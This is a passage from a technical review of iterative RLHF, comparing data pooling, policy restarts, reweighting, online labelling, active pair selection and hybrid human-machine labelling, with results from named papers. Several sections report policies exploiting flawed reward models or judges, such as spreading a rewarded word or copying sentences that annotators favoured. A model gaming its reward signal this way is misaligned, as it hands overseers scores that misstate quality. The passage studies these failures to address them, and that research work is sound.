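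The flattening also doesn't prove that the process is settling down. Ideally, the rounds would reach a stable reward model, meaning that developers would get the same model again if they trained a policy against it and refitted it on that policy's responses. A theorem on models that influence their own future data guarantees steady convergence to such a point under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally breaks this condition, because a slightly different reward model can produce a very different policy.

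### The price of each choice

Pooling needs no additional human judgments, but each round's reward model takes longer to train than the last. If every batch is the same size, four rounds of pooling process ten batches in total instead of four, and ten rounds process 55 instead of ten. Reward-model training is usually a small part of the total computing time, though. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reports that, for a model with 1 billion parameters on eight A100 processors, training the reward model took 42 minutes and PPO took 507. At those rates, pooling over four rounds would add about 11% to the total computing time. The overhead would usually be smaller, because the paper's dataset had about 278,000 comparisons, far more than people would normally supply in one round.

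With an ensemble of old reward models, each member has to score every response throughout PPO, so memory and computation grow with the number of rounds. Averaging the models' weights avoids this because only one model has to run.

Restarting the policy discards earlier training. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, four rounds took 24,000 PPO steps, but the final policy had gone through only the last 6,000. The earlier steps were still somewhat useful because they produced the responses for later comparisons. The larger drawback is that each new policy has to start over from the same model, which limits how far it can get in one round.

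Continuing from the last policy avoids that limit but makes it easy to overlook how far the policy has moved from the starting model. Developers who continue often measure the KL penalty from the latest policy, so the penalty starts at zero each round. The total divergence from the starting model can be much larger than the sum of the divergences from each round. In a simple case where every round moves the policy equally far in the same direction, the square roots of the divergences add up, so four rounds of 10 nats each leave the policy 160 nats from the starting model.

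### Reweighting old comparisons

Every round so far has needed new judgments, but Ackermann and colleagues tried to improve the reward model without any. They kept the original comparisons of the starting model's responses and changed how much each one counted.

One argument is that a reward model can't represent people's preferences perfectly, so it must be wrong somewhere. Even training it on unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses would keep its errors small only on those responses, not on the ones the policy writes now.

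Importance weighting, a standard statistical correction, addresses this by multiplying the loss for each comparison by

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w\,|\,x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\,|\,x)\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\,|\,x)}$$

Here y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected responses to prompt x, and the two policies are the current one and the starting model. A pair has a weight of 4 if the current policy is twice as likely as the starting model to generate each response, and 1/4 if it is half as likely.

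The method alternates between training the policy and correcting the reward model. PPO runs for 100,000 sampled responses, then the researchers compute the weights and retrain the reward model. PPO then continues from the current policy, which also becomes the new reference for the KL penalty. The table gives win rates against the reference responses in each dataset. An 8-billion-parameter reward model simulated the annotator for both the original comparisons and these results.

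| Policy and task | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three seeds, and the others are single runs. The gains were large for summaries and small for chat. In a separate run, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the simulated annotator, and the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% after three stages. When the researchers extended one summarisation run to five stages, the win rate levelled off, reaching 74.4% after the fourth stage and 74.9% after the fifth. Three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard PPO.

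It is less clear that the weights caused these gains. Raw weights are unusable for long texts. If a pair contains 100 tokens in total and the current policy makes each one 10% more likely, the weight is about 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore capped each raw weight at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. No comparison can then count more than 0.3% above its normal weight, and a pair that the current policy is a billion times less likely to write loses only about 2% of its weight, so the retrained reward model learned from almost the same data as the original.

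Much of the improvement comes from another part of the method, moving the KL reference to the current policy. In a single-seed test on summaries, standard PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Weakening the KL penalty in standard PPO did not do as well.

Replacing the reward model may also help, regardless of the weights, because the policy can no longer exploit mistakes specific to the old one. The ablations don't include retraining the reward model with equal weights, which would separate the two effects. Results for powers from 0.001 to 0.03 varied between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear pattern, so differences of a few points between single runs may be noise.

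Reweighting also provides no information about responses the starting model never wrote, however good the weights are, because it only changes how much each judged response counts. Developers could still use it between rounds of human feedback with little compute, provided they know how likely each response was under the model that wrote it. They can save these probabilities along with the comparisons.

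### Continuing from the last policy at 70 billion parameters

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, ran three rounds with a far larger policy, Llama 3 70B. Each round started from the previous round's policy and also used it as the new KL reference. Their training method resembles DPO, but the policy learns to match the size of the gap between two responses' scores. The reward model Nemotron-4-340B-Reward served as the simulated annotator.

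They compared two ways of running a round. In the offline version, the annotator scored one batch of the current policy's responses at the start of the round. In the online version, it scored new responses at every step. The table shows win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval prompts and on held-out prompts from the same collection of user conversations as the training prompts.

| Round | Offline, user prompts | Online, user prompts | Offline, AlpacaEval | Online, AlpacaEval |
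|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 85.7% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 92.2% | 93.8% |

On the user prompts, online training was almost ten points ahead of offline training after the first round but no longer ahead after the third. Two offline rounds worked about as well as one online round. Sun and colleagues recommend repeated offline rounds for teams with enough human labelling.

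The win rates overstate how much the gap closed, because there is little room left above 90%. In average score on the same prompts, the online policy's lead only halved, from 0.16 to 0.08. Each figure for the 70-billion-parameter model also comes from a single run.

In these rounds, the policy trained directly on the annotator's scores, without a smaller reward model that it could exploit as an imperfect copy of the annotator. When Sun and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the annotator's comparisons and ran one round of online training against it, the 70-billion-parameter policy beat the starting model on only 52.9% of the user prompts, compared with 81.7% for DPO on the annotated data. During this online training, the reward model's score kept rising while the annotator's fell.

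This helps explain why continuing from the last policy worked for Sun and colleagues but failed for Wolf and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues' small policies had overoptimised against a weak reward model before the next round began, while Sun and colleagues' policy had not. Ackermann and colleagues also continued from the last policy successfully, with a KL penalty weight of 0.05 or more. That is at least 500 times Wolf and colleagues' value, although the weights are not strictly comparable because the reward scales differ. Continuing seems reasonable when each round stops before quality falls, but risky when nobody has checked whether it fell.

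### From small models to large ones

Wolf and colleagues justified using a small policy by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly changed the shape of the overoptimisation curve. That finding covers a single round against a fixed reward model, so it provides no evidence about whether a larger policy would recover better from a bad round. For large models, the advice to restart is therefore less certain than the advice to pool.

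The size of the reward model probably matters more. Going from 70 to 160 million parameters narrowed the differences between methods, and reward models in practice have billions. In small simulations for *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) likewise found that repeated rounds were more likely to reinforce errors when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. With a larger reward model, developers may lose less by choosing the cheaper option.

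The benefit of pooling should also shrink as batches grow, though slowly. Under the law Aouad and colleagues proposed, which is only a rough guide for repeated rounds, going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises the achievable gain by about 10%, while going from 100,000 to 400,000 raises it by about 6%. Old data can also protect skills that recent batches don't cover. For example, Meta's Llama 2 team saw some abilities decline when it trained a round only on the previous round's samples.

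One experiment combined pooling and restarting on a larger model. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B so that its better answers often contained the word "AI" and its worse answers did not. GPT-4.1, the simulated annotator, ranked responses for quality, regardless of whether they contained the word, but the reward model still learned to score it highly. After the first round, nearly every response included it.

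Hahm and colleagues then ran four more rounds, each with responses to 2,560 new prompts. In the second and third rounds, the word spread through the policy's responses as quickly as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and was largely under control only in the fifth, when the policy's win rate also improved more slowly. Averaging the weights of several reward models in a single round did not help, and the word again appeared in almost every response.

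The correction was slow because the new comparisons contained little evidence about the fault. When both responses in a pair include the word, the annotator's choice gives no information about the word's value. In 41% of the original pairs, only the preferred response contained the word. If none of the new pairs were of this kind, they would have diluted that share to about 14% by the fifth round without contradicting the misleading pairs. Pooling therefore keeps the errors in old data as well as the useful information, and faults that spread to every response can take several rounds to fade. Ordinary faults may fade sooner, because the link between the word and quality was artificially strong in this model.

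None of the experiments on larger models compared restarting with continuing under the same conditions. A team can run this test itself, because both options use the same comparison data and reward model. It can train one policy from each starting point and have people compare the results, which requires one extra PPO run and a few hundred judgments.

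## Choosing which outputs people judge

In most of the rounds described so far, annotators judged whatever pairs of responses the policy wrote. A pipeline can instead select pairs for people to judge where the reward model's predictions are uncertain or wrong. Google DeepMind reports that choosing pairs this way, together with much more frequent updates, cut the number of labels needed more than tenfold, but those labels came from a simulated annotator. Two tests with human labels showed no benefit from selection.

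### Why a random pair often teaches little

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, DeepMind, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about the water in vegetables is positive or negative. Two of the policy's answers are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and an annotator's choice between them reveals at most a preference in wording. Another pair for the same prompt is "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice shows which reading of the comment is right.

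The loss for fitting a reward model explains the difference. When an annotator prefers response y_w to response y_l, the resulting change in the reward model's weights is proportional to

$$(1-p)\,\big(\nabla r(y_w) - \nabla r(y_l)\big)$$

where p is the probability the reward model gave to that choice, and ∇r(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the score of y fastest. If the reward model had already predicted the choice with 97% probability, the first factor is only 0.03. If the two responses are nearly identical, whatever raises one score also raises the other, so the second factor is close to zero. Random sampling produces many pairs of both kinds. Near-duplicates probably become more common in later rounds, since training tends to make a policy's responses less varied.

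A pair with a predicted preference probability near 50% may not be useful to label. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as labels arrive, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the judgments. If two summaries are equally good and annotators split evenly, more labels will not change that. A single reward model gives 50% in both situations, but an ensemble can distinguish them, as in this invented example with four reward models.

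| Pair | Predicted chance that A wins | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of one answer | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| A clear winner | 97%, 98%, 96%, 97% | 97% | 0.7 points |
| Two different answers | 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% | 50% | 35 points |

The last pair is the best one to label because two of the four reward models are badly wrong about it, whichever answer is better, and a human judgment helps correct them.

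### Four ways to collect 200,000 labels

Asghari and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They used 200,000 prompts for training, on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics, 1,000 more for choosing settings, and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The simulated annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human feedback. It converted the scores of two responses into a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled its choice from it, so its labels were noisy. Labels arrived in batches of 64. The researchers compared four regimes.

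| Regime | Which model writes the responses | When training happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | Every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels |
| Online | The current policy | After every batch |
| Information-directed | The current policy, with an ensemble choosing the pair | After every batch |

The periodic regime pools all the labels so far and retrains both the reward model and the policy from their initial weights. This combination performed best in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. Shorter rounds should work better, but each round requires retraining both models. The online regime avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch.

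Such frequent updates bring their own problem, because earlier online methods improve for a while and then collapse. In DeepMind's tests, returning to a version saved before the collapse or lowering the learning rate both sacrificed performance. Adding a small constant to the training signal worked better. For each response, the signal is

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where p is the reward model's probability that the response beats its partner, and ε is a small positive number that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. A positive signal makes the response more likely. Suppose p is 0.7 for the better response and 0.3 for the other. Without the nudge, their signals are +0.20 and −0.20. With ε at 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, they are +0.25 and −0.15. A likely reason this helps is that equal pushes up and down can gradually shift probability to text the policy never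 sampled, as DPO sometimes does. The nudge adds a net upward push on what the policy actually writes. A KL penalty also holds the policy near a moving average of its own recent weights.

#### A hundred extra heads

The information-directed regime needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which comes from differences between the scores of many scoring layers, or heads. DeepMind's reward model has a main head and 100 additional ones, each of which adds the outputs of two small networks to the main score. One network keeps its random initial weights, and the other trains on the labels. Where there are plenty of labels, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one, so the heads give similar scores, but the scores still differ where labels are scarce. All the heads share the rest of the reward model, so the additional ones increase the number of parameters by less than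 5%.

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. Each of the 100 heads predicts the winner of every pair, and the annotator receives the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the heads. In the plain online regime, the annotator receives two of the 16 responses at random.

The policy trains on more pairs than the annotator judges. For a labelled prompt, it trains on the judged pair and on the responses that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest. It then generates 16 responses to a new, unlabelled prompt and trains on two more pairs, the highest and lowest scoring and the second-highest and second-lowest. The annotator therefore judges at most one in four of the training pairs, and the reward model supplies the training signal for all of them.

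This reuse may explain why versions without a reward model could not match online training, although the best one that Asghari and colleagues built did somewhat better than offline training.

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed regime did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. At 20,000 labels, the periodic regime would still have been in its first round, collecting comparisons of the starting model's responses.

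### How far to trust the tenfold gain

The simulator that supplied the training labels also judged the final responses, on prompts the policy had not seen, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator's flaws would have scored well. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained small models with online DPO and used a weak judge for both the labels and the evaluation. The win rate often exceeded 90% even as accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. DeepMind's simulator is far stronger than that judge, so its errors are probably harder to exploit, but DeepMind's experiment has no independent check.

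The simulator is also more convenient than real annotators because its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the criteria behind them never change. With real annotators, an ensemble could wrongly treat disagreements between people as gaps in its data.

The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each regime's win rate with the curve

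$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. They then extended the curves until a million labels with the information-directed method matched a billion with offline training. A million is five times the number of labels in the experiment, and a billion is 5,000 times that number.

With curves of this form, the gain grows as a power of n, and the exponent depends on the ratio between the two values of b. The ratio has to be about 2.2 for the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million. A ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500. A modest error in either fitted curve therefore changes the projected gain severalfold. The tenfold gain at 20,000 labels doesn't depend on these curves.

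The comparison counts labels but not computation. The information-directed method generates 32 responses for each label, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for the new one, while offline training needs only two. The extra computation is probably worthwhile when labels are expensive. Timing may be harder to manage with people, because annotators would have to finish each batch before the policy could write the next, and 20,000 labels in batches of 64 would require more than 300 sequential updates.

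### Uncertain pairs or clear ones

Other experiments have given conflicting results about which pairs are worth labelling. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several selection rules under the same conditions. For each prompt, they generated responses with 30 open-weight models and used an ensemble like DeepMind's to predict the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that prediction. A language model judged the chosen pair. They then used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows gains in percentage points over the untrained models, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

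| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst after judging all | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality was far better, and 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues explain that comparing two strong, similar answers gives DPO a weak and noisy signal, while comparing a good answer with a poor one gives a clear signal. For the reward model, uncertain pairs were slightly better than random ones, but the difference was just below the 2 points the researchers treat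 as significant.

DeepMind's method fits this pattern better than its choice of uncertain pairs suggests. It uses the annotator's labels on those pairs to fit a reward model, and much of the policy's training uses the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Choosing uncertain pairs makes more sense when the labels train a reward model than when they train the policy directly through DPO. Even for reward models, *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends choosing pairs that differ moderately in reward and cover a wide range of responses.

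But a wide predicted gap doesn't always help DPO. Oh and colleagues selected the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. They tested this rule on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with judges that ranged from a small classifier to GPT-5. The rule didn't consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

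They suggest that responses from the current policy are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. The two experiments also used different kinds of candidates. Melikidze and colleagues chose among 30 models of very different ability, so large gaps were easy to find. Responses to a prompt from a single policy are much more alike, and the candidates in a hybrid pipeline usually come from one policy.

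Selection did make training more stable for the weakest model, Gemma 2B. With random pairs, some of its runs on harmlessness data collapsed, and benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points on average, depending on the judge. Accuracy barely changed with selected pairs. The difference between random and selected pairs was much smaller for the stronger models.

How well a selection method works can also depend on the model being trained. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that its method led to higher rewards than random selection on summaries and long answers to questions, for both Gemma and Llama 2. Another method in the same tests did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama 2.

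### Exploration bonuses

Outputs can only be selected from responses the policy has written. If the policy gives an excellent response once in a thousand attempts, 16 samples will miss it 98% of the time. Exploration bonuses address this by changing the policy itself, adding a term to the training objective that favours responses about which the existing labels provide little information. The assumption is that some of these responses will turn out to be good.

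*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves that, under the usual KL penalty, the exploration bonus in the theory behind several earlier methods doesn't change the policies that training leads to. Under some other penalties, the bonus favours responses the reference model already gives often. The earlier methods could still work in practice because their code used approximations that changed the bonus.

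After three rounds with a simulated annotator, the paper's corrected bonus raised Llama 3 8B's win rate over its starting model from 73.1% to between 74.3% and 75.0%, depending on the version. The benefit was larger on mathematics when the model trained only on problems it had failed to solve in two attempts. On three tests, the average share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to about 62%. A program checked those answers, so no annotator had to recognise an unfamiliar response as good.

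A bonus can also lead to unhelpful comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* gives an example with one good response and two equally bad ones. If the good response has not yet appeared in a comparison, the labels contain no evidence about how it compares with the bad ones, and the bonus in a method called VPO makes both bad responses more likely. The annotator then compares the bad responses with each other, so the labels still contain no evidence about the good one. With a reward range of 1 and β at 0.1, the paper's theorem gives at least a 16% chance that the policy stays far below the best value for about 11,000 comparisons. The paper proposes pairing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. This method has a theoretical guarantee, but only for a simplified problem with a fixed list of responses and no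 prompts.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases the bonus on past comparisons. The method represents each response as 512 numbers taken from the language model's internal state and records how the responses in past pairs differed. Pairs that differ in other ways receive a larger bonus. A reward model again judged the pairs in place of human annotators. After three rounds, the Llama 3 8B policy scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1 for repeated DPO and 40.1 for the best earlier bonus. On prompts like those used in training, its win rate was 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for repeated DPO.

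These gains look small beside DeepMind's, but they are measured differently, as extra quality for a fixed number of labels. Where quality improves slowly with more labels, a gain of a point or two can mean that far fewer labels are needed to reach the same quality.

### Selection with labels from people

Gleave and Irving tested ways of selecting comparisons on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries that people had already compared. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the human label for the one it rated most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried three selection rules: choose the pair with the least certain prediction, the pair with the most disagreement within an ensemble, or the pair with the highest score from one randomly chosen ensemble member. Over five runs, none of the rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

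For the first rule, they blame aleatoric uncertainty. The rule gives priority to pairs on which people disagree, but each label on such a pair is close to random. An ensemble should avoid this problem, so they checked whether disagreement within the ensemble indicated error. They replaced the human labels with those of a model whose exact probabilities they knew, and compared the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its error. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by disagreement also ranked them by error.

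Gleave and Irving suspect the ensemble's members were too similar, since all of them started from the same pretrained language model. Christiano and colleagues' earlier ensembles had improved label efficiency in about three-quarters of their simulated robot and Atari tasks. DeepMind's heads also share one pretrained network, and the permanently random components are meant to keep them different. Gleave and Irving also acknowledge that testing only existing pairs may understate the benefit of selection, because newly written pairs could be more informative.

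The other test, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), used simulated control tasks. The researchers developed their method with simulated labels that always favoured the behaviour with the higher true reward, and it matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks. They had designed it for a single annotator. When they switched to labels from many crowd workers, no method did better by choosing comparisons actively than by choosing them at random, and none predicted the labels well.

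Both tests used existing human labels, so they don't show how annotators would respond to a stream of pairs chosen for their difficulty. Such pairs might take longer to judge and lead to more mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of selection even if the algorithm chose well.

One response is to choose annotators as well as pairs. Liu and colleagues describe methods that send each question to the annotator whose expertise should be most useful, including one that selects conversations and annotators together.

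### Sending people only the doubtful labels

Selection can also divide the work between people and a language model. In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have the language model label every response pair in a fixed set, then ask people to correct the labels most likely to be wrong.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a description of the task and the user's criteria.
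2. A reward model trains on a random quarter of the labelled pairs.
3. The reward model scores both responses in each pair, and the pairs are put in order of the preferred response's lead. A large lead means the label fits the general pattern the reward model has learned. A small or negative lead means the label conflicts with that pattern, or that the reward model found no clear pattern in the pair.
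4. The procedure reverses the labels with the most negative leads automatically, because they contradict strong patterns. People judge the pairs that come next in the order.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the machine labels with larger leads. The early cycles leave out many doubtful machine labels, and later cycles admit more of them.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. The final reward model then labels the whole dataset, which is used to train a policy with DPO.

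Each cycle used human labels for 4% of the quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 161,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, human labels for 6% of the pairs (about 9,700) raised accuracy on test pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, labels for 7% (about 6,500) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

Both the human labels and the way the procedure used them mattered. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five cycles without human labels left accuracy on HH-RLHF at about 75%. Adding human labels, but neither repeating them nor leaving out doubtful machine labels, left it at about 76%. The full procedure reached 87.7%.

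The next table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |

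RLTHF's win rate was 2.1 to 2.4 points higher than that of full human labelling. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so this lead is close to what chance could produce. Even if RLTHF only matches full labelling, it does so with a fifteenth of the labels.

The last two rows of the table weaken that conclusion. No annotator took part in the experiment, and the "human" labels were corrected versions of those in the existing datasets. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the Reddit data. They treated the resulting labels as correct in all their experiments. Producing the 6% of labels that RLTHF used therefore required all of the original human labels.

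The correction also makes the task easier. It removes human choices that are hard for a reward model to fit, which are concentrated among the doubtful pairs that RLTHF sends to people. Real annotators would give noisier answers on those pairs, and the procedure would repeat each answer four times. Xu and colleagues argue that many of the original choices were mistakes by overworked annotators, who would make fewer if they had less to label. The reversed labels did train better policies, which supports the claim that many of the original choices were mistakes. A test with people is needed to show whether a lighter workload would bring their judgments close to the corrected labels.

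In a hybrid pipeline, developers would also need to apply RLTHF to new samples from the current policy in each round.

### Mistakes that selection misses

RLTHF finds a wrong label when the label conflicts with the general pattern the reward model has learned. If the language model makes the same mistake consistently, such as always preferring the longer summary, the reward model learns the mistake as part of that pattern. It then scores the wrongly preferred response well above the other, so the pair is not sent to a person. People do check a small sample of the confident labels at the start, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. On HH-RLHF that is at most 161 pairs, which would include only about eight examples of a mistake that affects 5% of the labels.

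*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) measured a similar effect in classifiers that detect hate speech on TikTok. For classifiers trained on human labels, 2% to 14% of errors came with more than 90% confidence. For those trained on a language model's labels, the share was 11% to 30% with one model and 21% to 39% with another. A system that sends only low-confidence cases to people would therefore catch fewer of the errors. RLTHF compares responses rather than classifying posts, but it relies on a similar signal.

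People can also contribute before the language model labels anything. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 project on reward-model data, language models followed nearly the same written guidelines as the human annotators and saw up to eight related examples with each new pair. This approach uses human judgments to improve many machine labels, though it may not help with mistakes the examples don't cover.

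In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), the reward model scores most pairs during reinforcement learning and a stronger language model judges the uncertain ones, with no people in the training loop. A pipeline could send people the pairs on which the stronger model is also unreliable, but confident mistakes would still get through.

The simplest protection is to reserve some human labels for randomly chosen pairs, which will include confident mistakes in proportion to how common they are. Random pairs also give an unbiased estimate of how often the machine labels disagree with people. Selected pairs can't provide this because the selection favours likely errors. With 400 random pairs, a measured disagreement rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2 points.

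## What rounds with paid annotators cost and gain

Most of the label savings described so far come from simulations. Several developers have also published accounts of rounds in which they paid people to judge the current policy's responses. The human evaluations in these accounts are mostly favourable, but they rarely show how much each round improved the policy. The most detailed accounts, from 2019 to 2024, are out of date because the models were much weaker than current ones and their mistakes were probably easier to spot.

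### From continuous labelling to weekly batches

OpenAI researchers began with the most frequent feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained 774-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators from the data company Scale AI repeatedly picked the best of four outputs. In the offline version, every output they judged came from the original model. In the online version, they kept judging the current policy's outputs while PPO ran, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times, using all the labels collected so far.

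The online schedule required most of the labels early. With N₀ labels before PPO and N in total, the number needed by the time a fraction f of training was complete was

$$N_0 + (N - N_0)\big(1 - (1-f)^2\big)$$

Halfway through training, three-quarters of the additional labels had to be in. If they were late, PPO paused until they arrived.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that this arrangement had major disadvantages. Labelling, reward-model training and PPO ran as one system, so a bug in any of them stopped everything, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline training to find it. Quality control was also difficult because by the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels.

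The researchers noticed too late a labelling problem in which annotators favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. The final policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers took this as a sign that the annotators were not judging the quality they were meant to judge.

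They recommended collecting labels in batches between training runs instead. This gives developers more time to check the labels and lets them fix one part of the pipeline without disturbing the others.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with 52-billion-parameter models and choose between two responses at each turn. Anthropic first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from a model without preference training, then 52,000 from best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 candidates. Another 22,000 came from newly trained policies, updated roughly weekly over about five weeks.

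For each update, Bai and colleagues added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Pooling the data and restarting the policy also worked best in Wolf and colleagues' later simulations. Because RLHF tends to make responses less varied, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons from annotators in 14 weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models, and trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 because Meta kept adding annotators and they worked faster with experience. The first seven batches together made up a fifth of the total. Early versions learned from the best of several sampled responses, and Meta added PPO towards the end.

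### How much people preferred the results

The benefit of judging newer outputs depended on the task. For story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues found almost none. With 5,000 labels each, annotators preferred the online policy to the offline one 50% of the time when the aim was a positive tone and 52% when it was vivid description. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, they preferred the online policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.)

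These tests used 1,024 articles or posts each, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points. But each figure compares one training run with one other, and results can vary between runs by much more than 3 points. In the same experiment, an online policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts. Doubling the labels is unlikely to have made the policy that much worse, so the advantage of online collection could be partly due to chance.

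Bai and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. Crowdworkers had clearly preferred the policy trained with the weekly data to an earlier one, but the newer policy also used about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. The researchers therefore trained two new policies with the same settings and number of comparisons. One used the 44,000 early comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 from each of three sources: the early model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

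This is good evidence that comparing better responses can be more useful than comparing the starting model's responses. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixed data came from best-of-n sampling. Bai and colleagues also expected that their crowdworkers had improved during the project, which may have made the later labels better. On average, crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

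To save money and time, Meta used its latest reward models to compare candidate Llama 2 models in each round, and had people check only the major versions. Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT in helpfulness and safety after the third version, by the reward models' scores. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the latest version beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time.

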